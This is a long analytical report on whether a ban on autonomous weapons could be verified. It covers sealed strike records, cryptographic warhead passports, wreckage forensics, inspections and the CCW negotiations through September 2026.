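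Someone also has to build glass boxes that every side trusts. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the same problem for the tamper-resistant AI chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. That would suit a data centre, but a commander would not accept a weapon that might lock in battle. A glass box could record the mismatch and let the weapon keep working. Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, sampling one in every thousand devices would give inspectors a 63% chance of finding at least one of them.

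Unregistered weapons are a more serious gap, because no seal can show that an attack is missing from the records. Gubrud and Altmann argue that militarily useful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to hide. They would require every state to register its remotely operated weapons, punish violations under its own law, and oblige soldiers and citizens to report them. Altmann also proposes inspections of bases, observers at exercises, and the use of evidence from witnesses and the internet. The argument about testing is convincing for a new swarm but much weaker for software that turns an existing drone into an autonomous weapon. Engineers could test much of that software in simulation or while an operator appeared to be in control.

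Even an accurate record of a human order may not show that the operator exercised judgement. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, cites concerns that time pressure can make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". Suppose an operator approves 40 targets in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each. All 40 attacks would have a valid order, a named operator and a matching hash, even if the operator had too little time to assess the targets.

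Gubrud and Altmann argue that a commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and would otherwise have to hold fire. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to attack it. They criticise the Pentagon's directive for requiring an operator to "select" targets without explaining what that involves. If the machine offers only one target, saying "go" might count as selecting it.

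The proposed standard may be too strict. It forbids the commander to rely even on "preprocessing of raw data", but almost everything on a modern radar screen has been processed. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit most attacks on targets that nobody can see directly. A looser rule would allow the problem the standard is meant to prevent. For example, a sealed record of the Tornado shootdown would have confirmed that people ordered the attack, even though they relied on the computer's classification.

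The treaty body could still use sealed records to check how quickly operators approved targets, without seeing any video. If a unit's operators approved nearly every target within a few seconds, that would be good evidence that they were exercising little judgment. But the treaty would have to define what counts as too fast, and a quick decision may be reasonable when the operator has watched the same vehicle for an hour.

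The scheme would catch some errors. If Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown is right, a sealed record would show no order to attack, and the attack would be a violation unless the exemption covered Patriot. But a record of the BrahMos launch would show that India had complied, because people fired the missile.

### Newer cryptography

The scheme was still a concept when Altmann restated it in 2024. He proposed starting with simulations and then testing hardware with the help of governments, as Britain and Norway have done for nuclear disarmament.

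A related system for nuclear warheads is further along. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead that gains an entry whenever someone moves, repairs or dismantles it. The owner sends the rival a hash of each entry but keeps the details private. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

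Each passport entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter an old entry without breaking the chain. A glass box that chained its records of drone attacks in the same way would expose a deletion, but not an attack it had never recorded.

Perry also seals each item in an entry separately, so the owner can open one item, such as the location, and keep the others sealed. In a drone's record, a state might open the time of the order and the weapon's mode but not the video, which could show how well the drone's cameras work. Perry mixes a secret number into each item before sealing it. Otherwise, a rival could guess the location by hashing the name of every known base until one matched.

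The system runs every item through both an American and a Russian hash function and joins the results, so neither side has to rely only on the other's function. Someone would have to break both functions to cheat.

The most ambitious feature is the zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces someone a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. Perry uses it to show that each new entry obeys the treaty's rules, for instance that a warhead's journey took a plausible time. For a drone, the statement might be that a registered operator gave an order before the weapon fired. On a rented cloud computer, each proof took more than four minutes to prepare, about 33 minutes to produce, and less than 25 milliseconds to check. Producing a proof is therefore far too slow for approving a shot but fast enough for an inquiry.

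These proofs deal with short entries, and a proof about several minutes of video would need much more computing. A computer can prove only what someone has expressed as an exact rule, such as "the order came before the shot", so it can't prove that the operator understood what was on the screen.

The cryptography also doesn't make false data true. Perry writes that any verification system "ultimately relies on accurate underlying data". He has good reason to expect accurate data on warheads, since a government that kept false records of them might lose track of one. A government has less reason to keep accurate records of who ordered a drone strike, because its army can fight just as well with false ones.

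In *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, Li, Zhu and Lyu propose applying zero-knowledge proofs to the AI model itself, so that an international body could verify that the model obeys humanitarian rules without seeing how it works. They would sort models into legal tiers by adding up scores for computing scale, data sensitivity and degree of autonomy. Computing scale is a poor guide to danger here, because a small program can fire a weapon. A proof about a model also would not show whether the drone was running that model when it fired.

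### Weapons that have not fired

The scheme checks attacks, so it cannot assess a weapon that has never made one. A thousand armed drones, all able to attack on their own, could patrol a disputed strait for ten years and produce no record to examine. The first evidence of that ability would be an accidental attack, which the ban was supposed to prevent.

The glass boxes could record each weapon's mode every minute, even when nothing happens. But they would have to get this information from the weapon's own software, which brings back the original problem. States also might not want a rival to learn from the records how many of their weapons were ready to fire. A physical switch that cut the firing circuit until an operator's signal arrived would be easier to check, provided that inspectors could confirm that nothing bypassed it. But waiting for the signal would bring back the delay that autonomous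 weapons are meant to avoid.

Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who said that effective verification should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Checks after an attack can meet this standard in a long war, when inspectors might discover a state's first hundred autonomous strikes before it carries out the next thousand. They fail if a state saves a hidden autonomous capability for the opening hour of a war, because it would accept being found out a year later if it had won.

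According to Mittelsteadt, a second aim is to discourage cheating by leaving a state unsure whether it will be caught. Sealed records could do that in peacetime, when a government cares about its reputation. They could also make commanders more careful, since an unexplained shot would leave a record they could not edit.

### Could early release calm a crisis?

Altmann would have the treaty body wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting before checking it, perhaps for months, though probably not much longer than a year. The delay protects soldiers, because a fresh record could show an enemy where a drone was and what its operator could see. But the record then arrives long after ministers have decided whether to retaliate.

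A state could choose to release a record sooner. Altmann leaves open whether states would publish old records to show they had complied. He also suggests that, even without a treaty, a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. This arrangement could work within hours.

Suppose the frigate's gun shoots down the patrol aircraft at 10:00 and the ship automatically sends the record's hash to the intermediary by 10:01. If the government releases the record at 15:00, the intermediary can confirm within minutes that nobody has altered it since 10:01. A government that wanted to disguise a deliberate attack would have had one minute to forge the evidence, unless it had prepared the forgery in advance. If the hash had stayed on the ship until the next inspection, the rival would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the glass box in the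 meantime.

Checking the sealed record would quickly show whether it had been changed, but not always what it meant. If the log showed no order to fire and the track had an impossible jump in speed, the evidence might be clear enough on the first evening, but a classifier's error might take weeks to explain. Even a genuine record would not rule out that the government had deliberately loosened the gun's firing rules.

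The record could also reveal military secrets, as the BrahMos launcher's data could have. Releasing only selected items, as Perry's method allows, would protect some of those secrets, but a suspicious rival would wonder what the withheld items showed. Once states had begun to release records voluntarily, a government that released nothing would look guilty, even if it was only protecting secrets about its radar.

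A ban could also discourage states from admitting a machine error during a crisis. If the weapon is not exempt, a record showing that no person ordered the attack is the best evidence of an accident, but it also proves that the state broke the treaty. The government might therefore prefer to say that an officer fired by mistake. The treaty could reduce this temptation by treating a violation more leniently if the state reported it within hours and handed over the record.

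## Judging autonomy from outside: inspections, observation and wreckage

Sealed records depend on a state registering its weapons and keeping the recorders running. Its rivals will also want evidence they can gather themselves, by visiting bases, watching exercises or taking apart drones that come down on their side of the border. Earlier treaties relied on such evidence, but most dealt with objects an inspector could count, weigh or sample.

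### What earlier agreements checked

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each state declared how many it had and where, and foreign inspectors came at short notice to count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likens these checks to those of nuclear arms control. Russia left the treaty in 2023.

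Inspectors could count armed drones and control stations as they count tanks, which would make it harder to hide a large unregistered fleet. A base with 500 drones and only four operators' consoles would also raise the suspicion that many of the drones can attack without an operator. But the count itself would not show how many can do so, because that depends on their software, which doesn't matter when counting tanks. Small drones are also much easier to hide than tanks.

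The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military openness that also dates from 1990, covers activities as well as equipment. Under its 2011 version, states announce exercises of at least 9,000 troops 42 days ahead and invite observers to those of 13,000 or more. Inviting observers would also work well for autonomous weapons, but these troop thresholds would not, because fifty people might be enough to launch a thousand drones.

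The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has its own inspectors, who visit declared sites. A member that suspects another can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a 2021 source saying that none had ever taken place. The convention defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose, since many toxic chemicals have peaceful uses. A rule on human control could similarly permit software that steers a drone but forbid using it to choose targets. Challenge inspections could help to find unregistered drones, but engineers can replace a drone's software before inspectors arrive, whereas chemicals often leave traces after a clean-up.

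The treaties banning anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) have no permanent inspectors. Members report on their stockpiles and how they are destroying them, and campaign groups compare those reports with evidence from the field. Independent monitors could gather similar evidence about drones from photographs, wreckage and witness statements, without the accused state's consent. Their task would be harder because a wrecked drone may look the same whether a person or its software chose the target, whereas an unexploded bomblet is itself evidence of a cluster munition.

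Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that both treaties sound absolute but put complicated exceptions in their definitions. The cluster-munition treaty, for example, exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms and meets other conditions. An investigator can check the number and weight by opening the weapon and weighing the submunitions, but no instrument detects whether a person selected the target.

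A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. It has no inspectors and allows "dazzlers", which blind only temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth credit its success partly to this narrow scope, and they argue that rules about a new weapon's intended purpose last better than rules about its technical details. A requirement that a person choose every target would be about as simple. But armies can use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers, and they may have no equally good substitute for a weapon that reacts by itself. Permanent eye injuries would also help to expose a violation of the laser ban, whereas an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a remotely operated one.

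States have also become less willing to accept intrusive inspection. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Seventeen agreements from the 1990s included independent verification, but none from the 2000s did. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) predicts that governments will tolerate less expense in verifying AI treaties than they did for nuclear ones.

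### Evidence from combat and wreckage

Kallenborn thinks treaties on autonomous weapons should focus less on production, because building a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills. Hobbyists, for example, have built paintball guns that find their own targets. He would focus instead on how drones behave in combat and what investigators find in the wreckage, an approach he developed with Marcel Plichta in *Sherlock Drone*.

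The table lists the signs he proposes. The last three columns combine his caveats with some further ones.

| Sign of autonomy | Innocent explanation | How to hide it | Can rivals see it in peacetime? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone reacts faster than a person could | A person had already chosen the target, and only the steering was automatic | Program a delay | Only in exercises |
| More drones attack than operators could direct | The drones follow preset routes to targets that people chose | Spread the attacks over time | Only in exercises |
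| The flight log contains no order to attack | The crash damaged the log, or a person set the target before launch | Encrypt, erase or falsify the log | Only if a drone crashes or strays |
| The drone has no command receiver | It was flying to fixed coordinates, or took its orders through a cable | Fit a receiver and ignore it | Only if a drone crashes or strays |
| The drone has a processor made for AI | The chip steers the drone or sharpens the picture | Use an ordinary processor | Only if a drone crashes or strays |

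Reaction time is good evidence of autonomy when an observer can measure it. People need roughly a quarter of a second to respond to even a simple signal, so a drone that turned toward a vehicle a tenth of a second after it appeared could not have been waiting for an order. But an observer on the ground rarely knows when the vehicle came into the drone camera's view. A programmed delay of two seconds would also hide the fast reaction. The delay would sacrifice much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, but a state that wanted autonomy mainly to resist jamming would lose little by it.

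The number of drones is weaker evidence of autonomy than the rate of attacks. Suppose 300 drones attack and an operator needs 15 seconds to select a target and order each attack. If the attacks are spread over ten minutes, eight operators could handle them all. If they come within 30 seconds, they would require 150 operators, which is a lot but not impossible for a large army. Kallenborn suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events, since a swarm on preset routes cannot chase a moving vehicle. Observers would still have to distinguish drones that change course from drones that change targets.

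Kallenborn calls the lack of any means to receive commands a "strong piece of evidence" of autonomy. That claim is too strong without evidence of how the drone found its target. If an officer enters the target's coordinates before launch, the drone needs no receiver, but it does not select its own target. Some drones also receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, so an investigator who looks only for a radio would wrongly conclude that they had no means to receive them.

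A state could easily defeat this test by fitting a cheap dummy receiver to its autonomous drones. Suppose investigators think that 10% of drones of a certain type attack autonomously, and that they would find no receiver in the wrecks of 60% of the autonomous ones and 5% of the others. If they find a wreck without a receiver, there is a 57% chance that the drone was autonomous. But if dummy receivers mean that only 5% of the autonomous drones' wrecks lack one too, the probability stays at 10%.

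Kallenborn accepts that finding an AI chip proves little, but treats its absence as strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously. Mittelsteadt concedes that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone to act autonomously. This weakens Kallenborn's claim, particularly because small drones are the ones investigators are most likely to recover.

Wreckage is still worth collecting because Russia and Ukraine lose huge numbers of drones. Investigators can compare many examples of one model, so a state trying to hide its autonomy would have to disguise nearly all of them. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators don't have reference copies of their software as they do for commercial models. Home-made and heavily modified drones are also hard to examine, according to *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated air-power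 centre.

Investigators may also be able to establish a drone's capabilities but not whether it used them in a particular attack. A United Nations report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones could have the technology. Examining an intact Kargu-2 would not settle the dispute without a reliable log from the day of the attack.

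The software responsible for a mistaken strike is sometimes outside the weapon. On 28 February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in the Iranian town of Minab, where Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues, citing a Military Times investigation, say the likely cause was stale data in an AI-driven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. Investigators could identify the missile from its wreckage, but they could not find the outdated database entry that way. People had also deferred to the system, so evidence that a person ordered the attack would not have exposed the error.

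All these methods work poorly in peacetime, because rivals cannot measure the reaction time of a drone that has not fired, and they have no wreckage to examine. A stray drone might provide some, as when Russian drones came down in Poland in 2025, but a verification system cannot rely on stray drones.

### Mittelsteadt's inspections

Mittelsteadt's 2021 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers weapons that have never fired. In one version, a checkpoint between a drone's secret software and its weapons would let an AI pass on target coordinates but not the command to fire. This would show that something other than that AI had to order the attack, but not that a person had selected the target, which a human-in-the-loop rule also requires.

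Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an automated system elsewhere, rather than a person, could send the order to fire. The drone would pass the inspection even if a computer had replaced its operator. They think the restriction would still be useful, because the drone would have to stay in contact with that computer and an enemy could jam the link. This would be a handicap for a swarm far from home, but not for a ship's gun with its computer a few metres away.

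Physically separating the AI from the firing circuit looks like the most practical part of the study. If no wire or radio link connects the two, an inspector can check the circuit without reading any code. To cheat afterwards, engineers would have to rewire each drone, which takes longer than a software update and may leave visible marks.

Mittelsteadt suggests a device that would repeatedly compute a hash of the weapon's code between inspections and broadcast it to an observer, which would expose unapproved changes before the next visit. Inspectors would still have to approve every legitimate update. The broadcasts could also reveal the drone's position, unless the device stored its results until the drone landed.

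The monitor he proposes for a computer's radiation might detect a drone entering an autonomous mode it had not used before. A hash would not reveal this if the mode was already in the approved code. He cites research in which a similar method detected planted malware more than 99% of the time. But a cheating state would try to disguise the change, whereas the owner of an infected computer wants to find the malware.

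False alarms could also overwhelm the inspectors, because emissions change as chips age and when a drone flies near radars or power lines. If the monitor gave one false alarm in every 1,000 flying hours, a fleet of 1,000 drones that each flew two hours a day would produce two a day.

His least developed idea is to scramble the code so that it runs but inspectors cannot read how it works. He says that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that an expert could crack the best existing scrambling methods in about a day.

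Checking for AI chips depends on trends that may not last. Mittelsteadt relied on a 2019 forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that one type of specialised chip would soon make up 70% of the chips in AI systems. Harack and colleagues describe a broader test, in which a state shows that its weapon has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. The limit would have to fall as software became more efficient, and the test, like the chip check, would fail to detect a Phalanx.

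Scharre and Lamberth would avoid the problem by regulating features that outsiders can see. States could, for example, ban all armed small drones instead of only autonomous ones. Cold War treaties did something similar when they banned or limited whole classes of missile, whether or not each one carried a nuclear warhead. The obstacle, as with the broader ban that Altmann would have preferred, is that armies already use such drones in large numbers.

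### Watching tests and patrols

A large test programme is harder to hide than software. Satellites can photograph the range, the targets and the launchers, and a nearby ship or aircraft can record radio signals. An operator who steers a drone by video needs a steady stream of data, so a swarm that attacked targets with almost no radio traffic would raise suspicion that it was autonomous. Encryption would not hide the amount of traffic. But a state could transmit meaningless data to replace the missing traffic, or say that it was testing navigation.

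The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of tests. If a rival had a 5% chance of recognising any one test for what it is, independently of the others, it would have a 92% chance of recognising at least one of 50 tests, but only a 40% chance with ten. Fifty tests are more likely for a new swarm, and ten for an existing drone with new software.

Engineers make autonomous weapons safer by flying many drones in realistic conditions to find false tracks and bad interactions, but rivals may be watching these tests. A state that wanted to hide its programme would therefore probably test less, and its weapons would be more likely to fire by mistake. A treaty could reduce this incentive to avoid testing by allowing states to test the defences it permits in front of observers.

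Kallenborn adds that an army has to fit any new weapon into its doctrine, training, organisation and bases, all of which leave evidence. If a unit has a thousand drones but trains hardly any operators, there is reason to ask whether the drones are autonomous. Such evidence helps to show whether an accusation is plausible, but governments publish selectively and could train extra operators to mislead observers.

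In peacetime, rivals can check how an autonomous weapon behaves more easily than whether a human controls it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous naval vessels behave near other ships, and for how armed systems signal that they are about to escalate. Another navy could check a minimum-distance rule, for example, by radar, without knowing what software the vessel ran. But a ship's gun looks the same from outside in automatic mode as in manual mode until it fires.

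### Is a ban "technically unverifiable"?

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president, published its final report in 2021. The report's chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, calls arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission saw no feasible way for states to show one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, and states would refuse.

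NSCAI had other reasons to oppose a ban, including that it expected Russia and China not to keep their promises. But it thought the technical problem might be solvable. In a proposal close to the sealed-record scheme, it recommended research into weapons that produce records inspectors can authenticate, with challenge inspections when a state suspects a violation.

The commission was largely right about weapons that have never fired, since none of the methods above could reliably show that a drone on patrol is unable to attack by itself. But "unverifiable" is too strong for attacks that have already happened. Sealed records, wreckage and reaction times can all provide evidence, although a determined state could defeat each of them.

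Later research has not changed this much. In 2025 Harack and colleagues rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They were far more hopeful about computing in data centres, where they expected the same effort to make rules verifiable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) partly explains why: large-scale AI development needs a lot of physical equipment that outsiders can detect and measure. A drone's computer, by contrast, can fit in someone's hand. In 2026 Fujimoto and Benz still found no AI equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors take.

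Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions and focused on technical methods that could work on a large scale. They gave less attention to personnel and institutions, so a treaty that also relied on whistleblowers and inspectors might do somewhat better than their ratings suggest.

Harack and colleagues describe two ideas that they call speculative. In the first, special hardware would store a hash, or fingerprint, of the AI model a drone was carrying. Ideally, investigators could read the hash even from a damaged drone, without recovering the model itself, and check whether the model was approved. The second idea is to lock one approved model to each device permanently, but that would prevent updates. Neither would prove that a person had ordered a particular attack.

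### How much certainty is enough?

No treaty needs to catch every violation. If a state gains *G* from cheating undetected and loses *L* if it is caught, cheating does not pay on average when the chance of detection is greater than:

G ÷ (G + L)

If the penalty for getting caught is four times what a state would gain by cheating, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If cheating could win a war and the penalty were only a tenth of the value of victory, the chance would have to exceed 91%. Wreckage and witnesses might therefore be enough to deter cheating in a minor border dispute, but not in a major war.

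A treaty also has to protect honest members from false accusations. If its methods gave each of 100 honest members a 5% chance of a false finding every year, about five would be wrongly accused annually. After a few years, a cheating state could plausibly dismiss a correct finding as another mistake.

A state can accept less certainty about a rival's compliance if it can respond in kind. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could stop cooperating with verification hardware at any moment, but that the arrangement might still be stable if the other side could quickly do the same. With autonomous weapons, a rival could respond within minutes if it had kept an autonomous mode in its own drones. Every party would then have a reason to keep that mode ready. This would reduce the reward for cheating, but it would also leave large forces that could fire by themselves after a single change of setting.

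### Can an unverified rule restrain anyone?

Nearly 40% of the 128 agreements that Wan and colleagues studied had no oversight. That figure measures how often governments accept such rules, not how often they obey them. Compliance has varied among agreements without formal verification. States have respected the ban on blinding lasers, but some have violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation in kind matters more in war than a rule's legal status. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. Syria's government later used it against its own people, who could not retaliate. The landmine treaty came under similar strain in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

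A victim can retaliate in kind only if it recognises the violation. Soldiers can usually tell when they have been attacked with gas, but those attacked by a drone may never learn whether a person chose them as targets. They might wrongly conclude that the enemy had broken the rule and set their own weapons to choose targets automatically. Damage to a country's reputation also depends on proof. Wan and colleagues argue that the cluster-munition treaty has made it more damaging for a country to use those weapons, even though the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. However, cluster munitions often leave unexploded bomblets as evidence.

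NSCAI saw some value even in pledges that nobody could verify. It wanted the United States, Russia and China to pledge that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and wrote that such pledges "could still be stabilizing". It reasoned that each country would have less incentive to build a risky automated system if it was confident that the others were not building one. An unverified pledge may not create much of that confidence between rivals. Such a pledge is more likely to work when a government already wants to keep control for its own reasons, as most do with nuclear weapons.

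A navy that keeps a ship's gun in manual mode in quiet waters also gives up little protection, and it is less likely to shoot down an airliner or one of its own aircraft. It might therefore follow an unverified rule willingly. In a crisis, the captain has more reason to fear a missile attack, so the navy would be much less likely to follow the rule.

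## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to November 2026

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 agreement whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. By November 2026 the parties had agreed on a non-binding text and on two more years of work, but not on whether the talks should lead to a treaty.

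### From expert meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that any party can join. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) highlights the principles that international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, applies to autonomous weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

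At a CCW review conference in December 2021, most countries wanted to start negotiating new law. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed spending two years on a code of conduct instead, but few countries supported the idea. Forty countries were calling for new law by then, although China wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development. The conference agreed to only ten days of talks in 2022.

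In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and kept revising it as delegations commented. He told a preparatory meeting that the group had met for 30 days over three years, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript.

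Meanwhile the UN General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, passed three on autonomous weapons, all sponsored by Austria and other states. The votes were 152 to 4 with 11 abstentions in December 2023, 166 to 3 with 15 abstentions in 2024, and 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. In October 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the Red Cross read it as a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not binding, and a state that votes for talks in the Assembly can still resist particular wording at the talks in Geneva.

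### The text of September 2026

The group adopted its final report early on Saturday, 5 September 2026. The chair dates the adoption to Friday, 4 September, because he had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice for finishing after a deadline.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, had defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair put an interpretation of the new definition on record. He said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had not accepted some delegations' proposals to base the definition on purpose or primary function, which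 would have let a government exempt a drone by declaring that it was designed for remote operation. Under the chair's reading, a drone that can attack by itself is an autonomous weapon even if its owner normally keeps that mode switched off.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets". If officers have identified a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group themselves. If they give the weapon only a category, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon decides which ones to attack, the definition covers it. By this test, a Phalanx ship gun is an autonomous weapon, because its crew gives it a class of fast incoming objects and the gun picks the target. But the definition may still change, and the December draft mentioned excluding certain types of system, for which close-in ship defences would be obvious candidates.

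China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on keeping the word "lethal", according to Bruun and colleagues, while most states wanted to remove it. As a compromise, the December draft kept the word but added that a weapon still counts if someone uses it without killing anyone, for example to destroy an object. The draft would therefore cover a gun that fires only at missiles.

On the human role, the December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It listed several measures:

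- A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- Safeguards against the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during use.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
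- Use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The final text keeps the requirement for human judgement and control, which people can exercise "directly or indirectly", as Italy's delegate put it. Italy welcomed its measures for putting judgement and control into practice, but Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply them.

Türkiye said before adoption that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" over a weapon in every phase of its use. No other delegation has to accept this interpretation, but it fits the December wording, which provides for limits on a weapon's use but does not require a person to order each attack. An officer could satisfy that wording by setting the area, the period and the type of target, and then letting the weapon fire by itself. The CCW text is therefore much weaker than a rule requiring a human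 in the loop.

Its measures against unintended engagements deal mainly with the people who use the weapons. Under the December draft, states would provide understandable displays, written guidance and training, carry out realistic testing, and take measures against automation bias. These are sensible responses to cases like the Patriot shootdowns, in which the crews had been taught to trust the computer. The chair said the final text contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand how a weapon works in different circumstances.

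Even this requirement had weakened during the last week. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the revised draft asked states to ensure only that a weapon "can be understood". In most of the air-defence accidents described earlier, officers who might have understood their equipment in a classroom misread it when they had a minute or less to decide.

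### What the negotiators removed

Human Rights Watch reported that the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The December draft did not contain these words either. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants noticed in January that earlier language on three of them had disappeared. All four were back in the draft of July 2026, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). On 3 September the chair kept the paragraph but added explanations, because some delegations objected that the terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. The group therefore removed the words a second time, during the last two days of a three-year process.

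A comparison with the December text confirms other cuts that Human Rights Watch lists. The final text no longer mentions design and development or ethical considerations, and it refers to compliance with humanitarian law instead of international law in general. Two days earlier, the chair had removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring unlawful weapons. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had.

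France's delegate later named other missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters. Türkiye was still interpreting a paragraph on mission parameters hours before adoption, which suggests that these limits were also removed late.

The table uses the words in their ordinary engineering sense to show what each requirement could have contributed after an accident.

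| Missing from the final text | How it could have helped to find an error |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Engineers would have to establish how the weapon should behave in a given situation, so investigators could tell a malfunction from normal behaviour |
| Reliability | The state would need an estimate of how often the weapon fails, so an unusual number of failures would point to a new fault |
| Traceability | Records would connect a shot to the sensor data, the software version and any human order |
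| Explainability | Engineers could find out what made the software fire and look for the same flaw in other weapons |
| Legal review of modified weapons | A major software change would prompt a new check before the weapon returned to duty |
| Limits on self-modification | Investigators would be more likely to test the same settings that were in use during the accident |
| Design and development | Builders would have to plan for recorders and clear displays from the start |

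Losing traceability probably matters most. Other wording may preserve some of what predictability covered, since the July draft prohibited using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. In its statement, Türkiye treated that paragraph as still in place just before adoption. But traceability has no obvious replacement, and without stored records investigators may be unable to use the other safeguards.

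The immediate practical effect is limited, because the text is not binding and a careful state can keep detailed records anyway. The Pentagon already requires testing and monitoring under its own directive. The greater harm is to future negotiations, where supporters will have to persuade every party to accept wording that some of them have just rejected.

### What governments want

The number of countries that favour moving to negotiations has grown quickly. Before the group's last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70, including 66 CCW parties. After the session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's membership. The same share would be a majority in the General Assembly, but it does not overcome an objection in the CCW.

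The table is based mostly on statements from September 2026 and on Bruun and colleagues' account of the 2025 talks. Israel's view of a treaty dates from 2021.

| Participant | View of a treaty | View of human control or of the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Wants negotiations on a binding protocol | People must always remain in control |
| Red Cross | Wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law | Human control needs detailed practical rules |
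| United States | Prefers national guidelines and further expert work | Judgement and control help states to obey the law but are not separate legal duties |
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions | Human control is important, but each state should decide its form |
| Israel | Helped to block negotiations in 2021 | Had reservations about "context-appropriate" control and wanted to keep the word "lethal" |
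| China | Supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus | Wanted to keep the word "lethal" |
| India | Wants more time for discussion and no competing sets of rules | The definition should cover only weapons that identify, select and attack |
| Türkiye | Opposes using the group's work as a basis for a treaty | The text does not require constant direct control |

Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that technology is advancing too quickly for another round of discussion. Its delegate said that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the issues left open in September.

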